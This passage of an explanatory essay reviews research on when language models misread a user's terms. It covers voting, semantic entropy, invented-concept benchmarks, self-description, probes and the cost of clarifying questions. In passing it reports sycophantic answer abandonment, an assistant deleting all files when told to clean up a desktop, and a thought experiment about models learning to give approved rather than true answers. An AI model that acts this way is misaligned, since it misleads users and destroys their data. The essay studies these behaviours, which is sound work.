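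Asking the model again often fails to expose the mistake. DeepSeek V4 Flash first gave its most likely answer to each of 761 synthetic questions, and 229 of these answers were wrong. It then answered each question ten more times with some randomness. On 93 of the 229 questions it had gotten wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer all ten times. A majority vote among the ten answers was wrong on 142 of the 229 questions, or 62%.

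Voting may help even less than this suggests. On another 61 of the 229 questions, the first answer was wrong but all ten samples agreed on the right one. If the first answer was the most likely one, each sample would be right at most half the time, and all ten would be right less than once in a thousand tries. The researchers probably collected the two sets of answers differently. These 61 cases make up most of the 87 errors that voting corrected.

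Using a second model as a check has a similar problem, because the two models often fail on the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with about 29% if their errors had been unrelated. Even a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could predict DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.85 when it had the answer key. Researchers can use these predictions to choose test questions, but a system answering a live question has no answer key.

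The study's main weakness is its questions. Language models drafted most of them, along with the answer keys. When two models checked 20 questions from each source, both supported the key on 18 of the synthetic questions and 13 of the contract questions, but on only 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions. The synthetic and contract results are therefore more reliable. One of the researchers reviewed 27 of these 80 questions, mostly ones on which the two models had disagreed, and found 14 invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing the 14 barely changed the results, but most of the other keys remain unchecked.

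The multiple-choice format also makes models pick one of four options, so we can't tell whether they would have asked what the term meant. A lawyer who saw only the reporting clause would notice the capital T, which in a contract usually marks a defined term, and would look for the definition. A model might also look for the definition if it could search the contract, or ask for it if it could reply freely. But the models in *Knowing but Not Showing* could reply freely and still rarely asked.

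### Where the definition has to come from

A model could try to fill the gap by writing down what the term probably means before it answers. Wu and Xiao tested this with DeepSeek's Flash models. They compared the original definition, a short one that another model drafted from the source, and one that the answering model wrote from its own knowledge. When writing its definition, the answering model knew the subject area but did not see the source. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

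| Definition supplied | Synthetic vocabulary | Reddit glossaries | Exchange manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Original, from the source | 96.6% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Drafted from the source | 94.9% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Written from the model's own knowledge | 70.8% | 61.6% | 74.0% |

On the synthetic questions, the original definition corrected 209 answers and made 6 correct answers wrong. The model's own definition corrected 86 and made 79 wrong, a net gain of only 7. On Reddit, the model's own definition made more answers wrong than it corrected.

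Some of the benefit of the source-based definitions may come from word overlap. On the synthetic questions, choosing the option that shares the most words with the drafted definition gives the keyed answer 69% of the time. But on 180 questions where none of the three definitions gave that kind of clue, the original definition still raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, while the model's own definition lowered it to 54%.

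A model can't recall a meaning that exists only in a document it hasn't seen. Models can also misjudge published definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) showed five models definitions from an international standard for software terms, some with a key word changed or a phrase removed. Most models caught the altered definitions but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem and often accepted a definition after pointing out what was wrong with it. A model is therefore unlikely to reliably catch mistakes in its own definition by checking it before use.

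Errors on contract questions were harder to correct than errors on the synthetic vocabulary. Adding the definition to each of 1,500 contract questions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.0%. A definition may refer to another part of the contract. For example, one question depended on an exhibit that was blacked out in the available copy. Faulty questions probably account for some of the other errors.

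On a separate set of 671 contract questions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%, while a model's paraphrase raised it to 90%. A company that builds a glossary for its AI system should therefore keep the original text and its references to other clauses.

### Why confidence gives so little warning

If models were less confident whenever they lacked a definition, a system could look definitions up only in those cases. A little arithmetic shows why this doesn't work. The chance that a model gives a particular answer is an average over the meanings it considers, weighted by how likely it takes each one to be:

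P(answer) = sum, over all meanings m, of P(m) × P(answer | m)

Suppose a model reads the clause about reporting misuse and gives 97% weight to the ordinary meaning of "Trademarks" and 3% to the narrow one. Asked whether the distributor must report the similar name, it would answer yes 98% of the time under the ordinary meaning and 5% of the time under the narrow one. Its overall chance of answering yes is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.05, or about 95%. Ten samples will all be yes about 61% of the time, and in most other cases only one or two will be no.

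If the model had instead split its weight 60 to 40, its chance of answering yes would be 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 61%. All ten samples would be yes less than 1% of the time. Disagreement among the samples would be a useful warning that the meaning is in doubt.

This calculation doesn't use the contract's real definition, so the model would be just as confident about a second contract that used "Trademarks" in the ordinary way, where yes is the right answer. Because the confidence score is the same for the wrong answer and the right one, its AUROC on such pairs is 0.5.

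On common words with a new meaning, neither disagreement among DeepSeek V4 Flash's ten samples nor its stated confidence predicted its errors clearly better than guessing. Their AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.46, and both margins of error include 0.5, the score for guessing. Both signals did better on invented words, where disagreement scored 0.64 and stated confidence scored 0.72. The model had no usual meaning to favour for these words, so it probably spread its weight more evenly across possible meanings.

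A model's confidence is more useful once the model has the definition. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. On contract questions, Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 without a definition and 0.87 with one. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong. But the increase is consistent with the fact that, once the meaning is given, the confidence score only has to reflect how well the model applied it.

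### What semantic entropy can and cannot catch

The idea of using disagreement to find errors is older than these experiments. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on a wide range of questions. The method asks a model the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then:

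semantic entropy = −sum, over all groups c, of p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Ten answers in one group give an entropy of 0. A split of six to four gives 0.97.

Semantic entropy can detect errors that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might answer "KRAS G12C" (correct) on one attempt and "KRAS G12D" (incorrect) on another. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. A simpler measure that treated different wordings as different answers scored 0.69. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

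Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it on errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples and on errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition of entropy, since an answer that never changes has almost none. A more informative result is that varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

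Common misconceptions produce the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong and models answer confidently but incorrectly.

A second model is a better check on factual errors like these than on missing definitions. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 78% overlap between GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which counts any wrong answer to a four-option question. But a large difference makes sense, because models can have different gaps in their factual knowledge while sharing the usual meanings of words. Detectors trained on a model's internal activity also did better than semantic entropy on repeated errors.

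Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which may make agreement between their answers less informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and nothing else changed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of maths problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also reduced errors, so its overall effect on voting was small. The study used maths and exam questions, and nobody seems to have repeated it with missing definitions.

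A model's answers can also be consistent when the question is ambiguous. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took clear questions and removed a detail, so that nobody could answer them without clarification. The five models they tested tended to settle on one reading, and measures of uncertainty were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Answers can differ even when all of them are right. For example, a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may give a different one each time. All 16 uncertainty measures in the study did worse when the test included either kind of question.

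One alternative is to measure how much a model's interpretations of a question vary, rather than how much its answers vary. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes generating possible clarifications of a question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating uncertainty from the variety that remains. A model that gives the narrow meaning of "Trademarks" only 3% weight when answering might still list it when asked for possible readings. But it might also list narrow meanings for every other capitalised word in the contract. The method also misses the right reading if the model can't think of it.

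### Concepts the model has never met

A model with no concept for a user's term should more easily notice the gap, since the term itself is unfamiliar. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested this with 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms in fields such as medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are names, mostly of events such as conferences and elections.

The researchers made each term by replacing half the words in a real one with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used it to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made each name by joining a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a less common phrase, such as "Intelligent Human". That combination sounds like the name of a conference. They then searched a text collection of more than two trillion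 tokens (words or parts of words) and discarded any invention that appeared in it. People who rated a sample found the inventions about as plausible as rare real concepts, although the invented names were less specific.

Since these concepts don't exist, any reply that describes one as real is made up. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the replies and counted a reply as declining to answer if it expressed doubt, asked for context or pointed out a problem with the question.

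Six small open models answered as if a nonexistent concept were real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. This is likely because "Does the term 'entermolecule chemistry' exist?" can be answered no, while a model that accepts the premise of "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" has to invent a meaning. Models also invented answers more often when asked what a term is used for or where its name comes from than when asked about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest this is because a wider range of answers would sound plausible.

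People who use their own term rarely ask whether it exists. Someone who tells a model to "make it a hallway poster" takes the concept for granted even more than someone who asks what a hallway poster is. The benchmark contains only questions, so it doesn't measure how often models go along with such requests.

The two cases also call for different replies. Nobody means anything by "entermolecule chemistry", so a model can correctly reply that there is no such thing. That reply wouldn't help the staff who talk about hallway posters, because they do mean something by the term and need the model to ask what it is. The benchmark gives equal credit for denying that a concept exists and for asking about it, so a good score doesn't show that a model would ask.

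The averages hide large differences between models. On a sample of the invented terms, Gemma 3 12B made up a meaning 87% of the time and Qwen 3 8B only 9%. But the models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so some of their success may come from general caution. The researchers also read 64 replies that declined to answer and found that 17% of them still contained false or made-up information about related topics.

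All six models came out in 2024 or 2025 and have at most 12 billion parameters. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model from 2025. On terms, its gap between the two questions was even larger. It invented an answer 35% of the time when asked about meaning and 3% of the time when asked about existence. On names, it answered wrongly about 29% of the time on both questions.

Newer models may be better at rejecting nonsense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that most models answered the nonsensical questions in BullshitBench v2, a set of 100, but that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than other companies' models. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from all companies accepted such prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, and that Claude models then began to challenge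 them more than 70% of the time.

Longer reasoning made the results worse for most of the other model families. Arena concludes that the ability probably depends on how developers train a model, not just on its size. However, a model can often spot a nonsense question using what it already knows, whereas it would have no way to know what a user's private term means, even if the term makes perfect sense.

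New words are closer to the case where a model lacks a word's meaning. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions. One example, "gapbunssa", combines one syllable from each of three words and means a sudden awkward silence. In an analysis of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words that first appeared in the year its training data ended.

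Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 19.5% of words newer than its training data when given only the word, and 41.5% when it also saw the word in a sentence. They counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so their results show how often models lack a new word's meaning, but not how often models say they don't know it.

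## Can a model tell what its own concept is?

To warn a user that "you may mean something different by this", a model needs to be able to describe how it uses the word itself. The manager who asked for "inactive customers" would spot the problem at once if the assistant replied that it selects accounts by their status. But if it replied that inactive customers are "people who haven't bought anything for a long time", the manager would agree, and the assistant would run the same query and misclassify the same 120 accounts.

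Let u(x) and m(x) be how the user and the model sort case x, and let d(x) be 1 if the model's stated definition covers x and 0 if not. In conversation the user can only compare d with u, but the errors come from the difference between m and u. A stated definition therefore helps only if d matches m. In this example d is close to u and far from m, so the definition hides the difference between m and u.

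The manager could at least read the query. A model that draws a poster doesn't write down its rule for "appealing", so the user may have only the model's description of that rule.

### Do stated definitions match use?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. With people, a correct definition is usually good evidence of understanding, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. The paper calls a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person with the right concept could answer all of them correctly. In these tests the keystone is the definition, and a model fails when it defines a concept correctly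 and then misuses it.

The researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The table shows how often the models then got a task wrong.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

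The paper reports a classification rate of 0.55, which is twice the raw error rate, scaled so that guessing would score 1. By raw error rate, the models did better at classifying than at the other two tasks.

These errors could mean that a model has a stable concept that differs from its definition, or that it has no stable concept at all. A model can report its own concept only if that concept is stable. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new conversation whether the result was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini.

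DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 39% of the generation tasks. A stable concept that differs from the stated definition would produce this pattern. However, the generation tasks also imposed extra constraints, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Some of the failures look more like slips than differences in concept. In another test, models made up questions, answered them and graded their own answers. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong. It seems more likely that Claude miscounted the generations than that it has an unusual concept of a cousin.

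It's also unclear how well people would do on the same tasks. Plenty of people can explain what a Shakespearean sonnet is but couldn't write one. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than testing people. For the psychological biases, the right answers were experts' judgments of Reddit posts, and experts can disagree about borderline cases. The models tested are also several generations old.

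Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts without using an answer key. In each of 3,951 tests, a model was asked to produce something with a particular property and then judge whether it had that property. A model fails when it rejects its own output, whether or not that output was right. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that the line had all of these attributes.

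The models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example of their own and 0.60 when they judged a list, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this test, not clearly better than chance. Repeating 200 of the tests five times usually gave the same result, so random variation explains little of the inconsistency.

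But consistency doesn't make a model right. The researchers compared the consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had identified. After they controlled for medical exam results, an increase of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The pattern appeared only between models. A single model did not make more mistakes on the concepts it used most consistently. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result, such as a general tendency to approve answers, which the researchers say they could not fully separate from consistency.

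A consistency test can show that a model has a stable rule, but not that the rule matches the user's or that the model would describe it correctly.

### Is the description about the model itself?

Both studies used concepts with public definitions, which a model can recite without any information about its own habits. A more direct test is to have a model predict what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with nine sets of behavioural tests and models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One set measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model then predicted its own rate for each subject.

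Across all nine sets, models' predictions of their own behaviour from a short description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Showing the model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what the other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. The leading models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. Models also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general.

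These tests concern rates of behaviour rather than the meanings of words, but they suggest that a model asked what it takes "appealing" to mean may describe how AI assistants usually use the word. That would be good enough if the model's own use were typical, but not if it followed an unusual rule, which is when a warning matters most.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model has better access to its own workings than an outsider does. The hypothesis is still in dispute. Researchers usually test it by giving another model the same evidence and checking whether that model explains the first one equally well.

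*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that trained models explained their own internal computations better than other models could, including more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its later behaviour more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts, and found that each model predicted the other's responses as well as the other model did itself.

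The conflict may arise partly because the studies tested different tasks, explaining an internal computation and predicting an answer. A user doesn't need the model to have special access, because an accurate description inferred from a log of its past answers would be just as useful. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that training on such a log improved some predictions but also changed the model's behaviour, so the trained model partly described how it had behaved before training.

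### Describing a newly learned word

Researchers rarely know exactly what a model's concept is, so they can't easily check the model's description of it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, avoided this problem by giving a model a concept they had chosen. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and trained only that word's embedding.

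Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It came with a preferred reply that showed the concept, such as a single-sentence answer, and a rejected reply in the model's usual style. Training adjusted the embedding to make the preferred replies more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the rejected ones. The team trained seven words this way, each on 2,100 examples.

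Nothing in the training described what the words meant. The researchers then asked the model for synonyms and put it through a twelve-question questionnaire about each word. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a longer description. To test a description or synonym, the researchers put it in a prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the replies moved towards the training examples:

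share of gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

For the concept of single-sentence answers, Gemma's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Using the new word closed 98% of that gap, which corresponds to replies of about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
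| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the words on average, so the model's descriptions do contain some information about a learned concept, though it may not come from introspection. The questionnaire's prompts used the new word, so the answers themselves could have shown the behaviour, and Gemini could have described that. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

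A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description of "wrong answers" told the model to be confused or unhelpful, give random words, cut its answers short and misspell things. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself, because a judge rates gibberish as very wrong. A reader would expect nonsense, but the training examples were only meant to be incorrect. In the earlier notation, d and m had similar effects on the score but did not cover the same cases.

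When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a similar way to the original word, though people see no connection between the two. Another suggested synonym, "record", had no effect, so odd requests don't shorten replies in general.

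A user who hears "I took you to want a lack answer" learns nothing, even though the description is in a sense accurate. A second model might not catch the problem, because it may respond to "lack" as the first does. Researchers need to test whether a description would help a user by giving it to people and seeing whether they can predict how the model will sort new cases.

The experiment used one small model and concepts that researchers had deliberately taught it, each attached to a single word. Models learn ordinary words like "appealing" from a vast number of texts, and their use of such words may be much harder to describe.

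### Signs of doubt in a model's activations

A model might carry signs that a reading is doubtful without mentioning them. Researchers look for these with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used pairs such as "Who was the president in 1989?" and the same question with "in Russia" added. The probe averages the activations at one layer into a list of numbers, h, and calculates:

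P(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training determines w and b. The probes correctly classified between 91% and 97% of new questions.

The researchers added random noise to the activations with the largest weights to find which ones mattered, and accuracy fell. Most of the signal came from one neuron each in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and from three in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes that used only these "ambiguity-encoding neurons" did nearly as well as probes that used all the activations, and the same neurons mattered most on both question sets.

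The team then changed the neurons' values while the models processed ambiguous questions that they had previously answered directly. On one question set, Llama now declined to answer or asked for clarification 52% of the time, compared with 18% for Mistral and 13% for Gemma. The neurons therefore affect the models' behaviour as well as reflecting a question's ambiguity. Training a model to act on a signal it already has may be easier than teaching it to recognise ambiguity from scratch.

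It's less certain that the probes are detecting ambiguity. The clear question in each pair is the ambiguous one with a detail added, so a probe could score well by detecting places, dates and other specifics. The probes also labelled about 89% to 98% of 1,000 ordinary trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions usually contain plenty of detail too.

*FinInteract* (2026) found a similar signal in newer Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, using questions about finance. In the two largest, a probe could also detect when a question didn't specify the company or other entity, or the definition of a financial measure. An undefined measure is closer to a concept mismatch than a missing date is. The experiment shows that this information is present in the models, but it doesn't show that they use it.

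Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, studied what happens inside a model when context settles a word's meaning. They replaced some words in recipes and children's stories with invented ones, then trained small models based on GPT-2 from scratch on the altered texts. "Structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmalade", which have unrelated meanings. "Papango" replaced both "papaya" and "mango", so it acted as a general term for the two fruits.

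The researchers compared activations for sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" and "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade". In the middle layers, the second sentence moved the activations towards those for "marmalade". For general words like "papango", adding "mango" or "papaya" made almost no difference. Nothing depended on which fruit the word meant, so the models may not have settled on one. Or mango and papaya may be too similar for the measurement to detect the change.

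If larger models also leave the meaning of general words open, a model that reads "appealing for a five-year-old" may not interpret this as bright colours until it starts to draw. A probe applied to the request before then would detect no such interpretation. This is speculative, since these models had six layers and a vocabulary of recipes or simple stories.

Nobody has shown that a probe trained on ambiguous questions can detect that a user's concept differs from the model's. Like a confidence score, such a probe would also give the same output for two managers who type the same request but mean different things by it. A probe might instead learn which words people tend to use differently, with labels from surveys like the one about penguins and seals. The model would still have to ask users what they mean by those words.

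### When neither side has a word for the other's distinction

So far, the user could understand the model's rule if the model described it. The hardest case is one in which the two divide up the world so differently that neither has a word for the other's distinction. Imagine a person who thinks of a bag as containing solid objects, and an AI system that represents small parts that constantly join and separate. To answer "How many objects are in the bag?", the system needs a translation, c, from a state of its own model of the world, s′, to a state of the person's:

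answer = Answer(question, c(s′))

The translation loses whatever the person has no concept for. If the system distinguishes kinds of bacteria and the person has only the concept "sick", two different infections may both be translated as "sick".

Training on answers that people approve might not teach a system this translation. The system could do just as well by predicting what the person would see and how they would answer. The two methods give different answers only when appearances mislead. If someone hacks a camera to show a cat in an empty room, translating the true state gives "no cat", but predicting the person's answer gives "cat". Predicting the person's answer may be simpler to learn, because it doesn't require translating between the system's picture of the world and the person's.

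Definitions carry the same risk, because a model could learn to give definitions people approve of while still sorting cases by a different distinction. This is a thought experiment about what training might produce, not a finding about existing models.

There is some evidence that people and models describe the same things in different terms. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and three AI models wrote for puzzles made of coloured grids. People were much more likely than the models to describe the grids in terms of objects, whether or not their rules were correct. However, the models' written rules may not reflect how they solved the puzzles.

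In their earlier position paper on human and machine vocabularies, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. They cite research on the chess program AlphaZero in which four top grandmasters learned concepts that were new to human players. The experiments with Gemma include a small example of such a word, which stood for replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference reply. This quality has no everyday name. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A person can use the word to request the quality without understanding it, so the word only partly meets the need to communicate about machine concepts.

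The opposing view is that a capable model can learn to reason in human terms. Its supporters point out that people and models have come to share more concepts as models have grown, and they expect the remaining differences to disappear. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. The evidence on ordinary words is mixed. In *The Grounding Gap*, larger models came closer to people when rating nouns but not in free association.

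Another argument for optimism doesn't require shared concepts. A distinction that people lack matters to them only if it has consequences they care about, and a model may be able to describe those consequences in ordinary language. A doctor doesn't have to explain bacteria to tell a patient that an infection will get worse. Similarly, an assistant could tell the manager that 30 people on the list have placed an order in the past year, even if it couldn't explain its own rule for "inactive". It would still need to know that recent orders matter to this manager, and reasoning in human terms isn't enough for that, because people differ from each other too.

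## Do models ask when asking would pay?

A question takes up the user's time even if it reveals no difference between the user's concept and the model's, so a model that asked about every word would be a nuisance. To judge whether models ask too rarely, we need to know how much time a question takes and how much it can save.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the model has understood the request as the user meant it, L the loss if it acts on a wrong reading, and c the cost of a question. If the model acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the only loss is c. The model should therefore ask when:

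(1 − p) × L > c

This is the same as asking when p is below 1 − c/L.

Suppose a wrong reading wastes 30 minutes of the user's time, a question takes one minute, and the model assigns its own reading a 90% probability of being right. Acting without asking wastes 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes on average, which is more than the one minute a question takes, so the model should ask. It should act without asking only if that probability is above 1 − 1/30, or about 97%.

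A model can apply this rule correctly and still make the wrong choice, because its estimate of p may be wrong. If a model is 99% sure of its reading, it calculates an expected loss of 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, and doesn't ask. If such readings are right only 70% of the time, the real expected loss is nine minutes, and asking would save the user eight minutes on average. Models tend to be overconfident in this way about redefined words, because they give nearly all the weight to the usual meaning.

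Underconfidence wastes less time than overconfidence. A needless question wastes at most the minute it takes, while a confident misreading can waste half an hour. A model that is 90% sure but right 99% of the time spends a minute on a question that saves 18 seconds on average.

If mismatches are rare, though, asking about every request can take more time than it saves. For example, if one request in 100 contains a mismatch and the model can't tell which, asking every time takes 100 minutes and saves 30. A detector that flags suspicious requests lets the model ask only about those. Asking about a flagged request is worthwhile if more than c/L of flags are correct, which is one in 30 here, so even a detector whose flags were wrong nine times out of ten would be good enough. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so it's a poor guide to tuning a detector when a mistake wastes much more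 time than a question takes.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer settles the matter. If that happens only with probability r, the model should ask when r × (1 − p) × L > c. In the example with 90% confidence, asking is worthwhile if the answer settles the matter more than a third of the time.

Finally, an answer can be used more than once. If the shop manager wants a list of inactive customers every month and nobody would notice a wrong one, a single question could prevent twelve mistakes in a year. Even a model that is right 99% of the time should then ask, because the expected loss over twelve lists is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 minutes, and asking takes only one.

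### Guessing, stating an assumption and offering two versions

A model that is unsure how to interpret a request can ask or guess silently, but it can also do the work and state the interpretation it used, or produce two versions and let the user pick.

This comparison keeps the 30-minute loss and the one-minute question. Suppose a stated assumption takes six seconds to read. If it's wrong, the user notices four times out of five and loses only five minutes while the model redoes the work. A second version takes two minutes to read and is right in four out of five cases where the first is wrong. The table shows the average loss in minutes.

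| Chance that the first reading is right | Guess silently | State the assumption | Offer two versions | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 9.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

With these made-up penalties, stating the assumption is better than asking when the model is more than 91% likely to be right. Guessing silently is best only above 99.5%, because the penalty for a short statement is almost zero.

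Offering two versions is never the best option in the table, but it can be for users who can't describe what they want. Someone who asks for an "appealing" poster may recognise the right one without being able to say what makes it right. Suppose such a user can answer the question only one time in five, and notices a wrong assumption just as rarely. At 70%, asking then loses 8.2 minutes, stating the assumption loses 7.6, and offering two versions still loses 3.8.

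Stating an assumption can reveal a concept mismatch that the model hasn't noticed. A model has reason to ask about a word, or to offer a second version, only if it notices that the word could mean something else. But if the assistant always reports how it selected the customers, the manager can catch a mismatch even if the model missed it. The statement has to be specific and describe the rule the model actually used. "Here are your inactive customers" only repeats the manager's word and gives the manager nothing to correct.

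The model must also make the statement before any step it can't undo. If it explains how it chose the accounts only after deleting them, the user can no longer correct the choice.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains an informal version of the rule above. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against "the inconvenience of asking the user", and first try to fill gaps from context or from trusted sources such as files and web searches. Its options include asking, stating its assumptions, and making an informed guess. It should usually attempt the task and tell the user what information would improve the result, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

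Its examples fit the calculation fairly well. A user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester should get an answer about Rochester, New York, with an offer to cover a different Rochester, because one reading is much more likely than the others and a wrong guess is easy to correct. A user who asks for the roster of "the giants" should get a question or an answer that covers every team, because the name fits two American teams and a Japanese one. The assistant may answer directly if it remembers that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan.

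These examples concern ambiguity, and others in the same passage concern missing details. Another part of the document comes closer to concept mismatch. In it, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Neither would see a gap in the instruction, because each has a clear idea of what cleaning up involves.

OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that under the new version, a model should cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The new version also warns against a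 model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) gives similar advice about long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it continues to work, or make choices that people can see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

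### Objections to frequent questions

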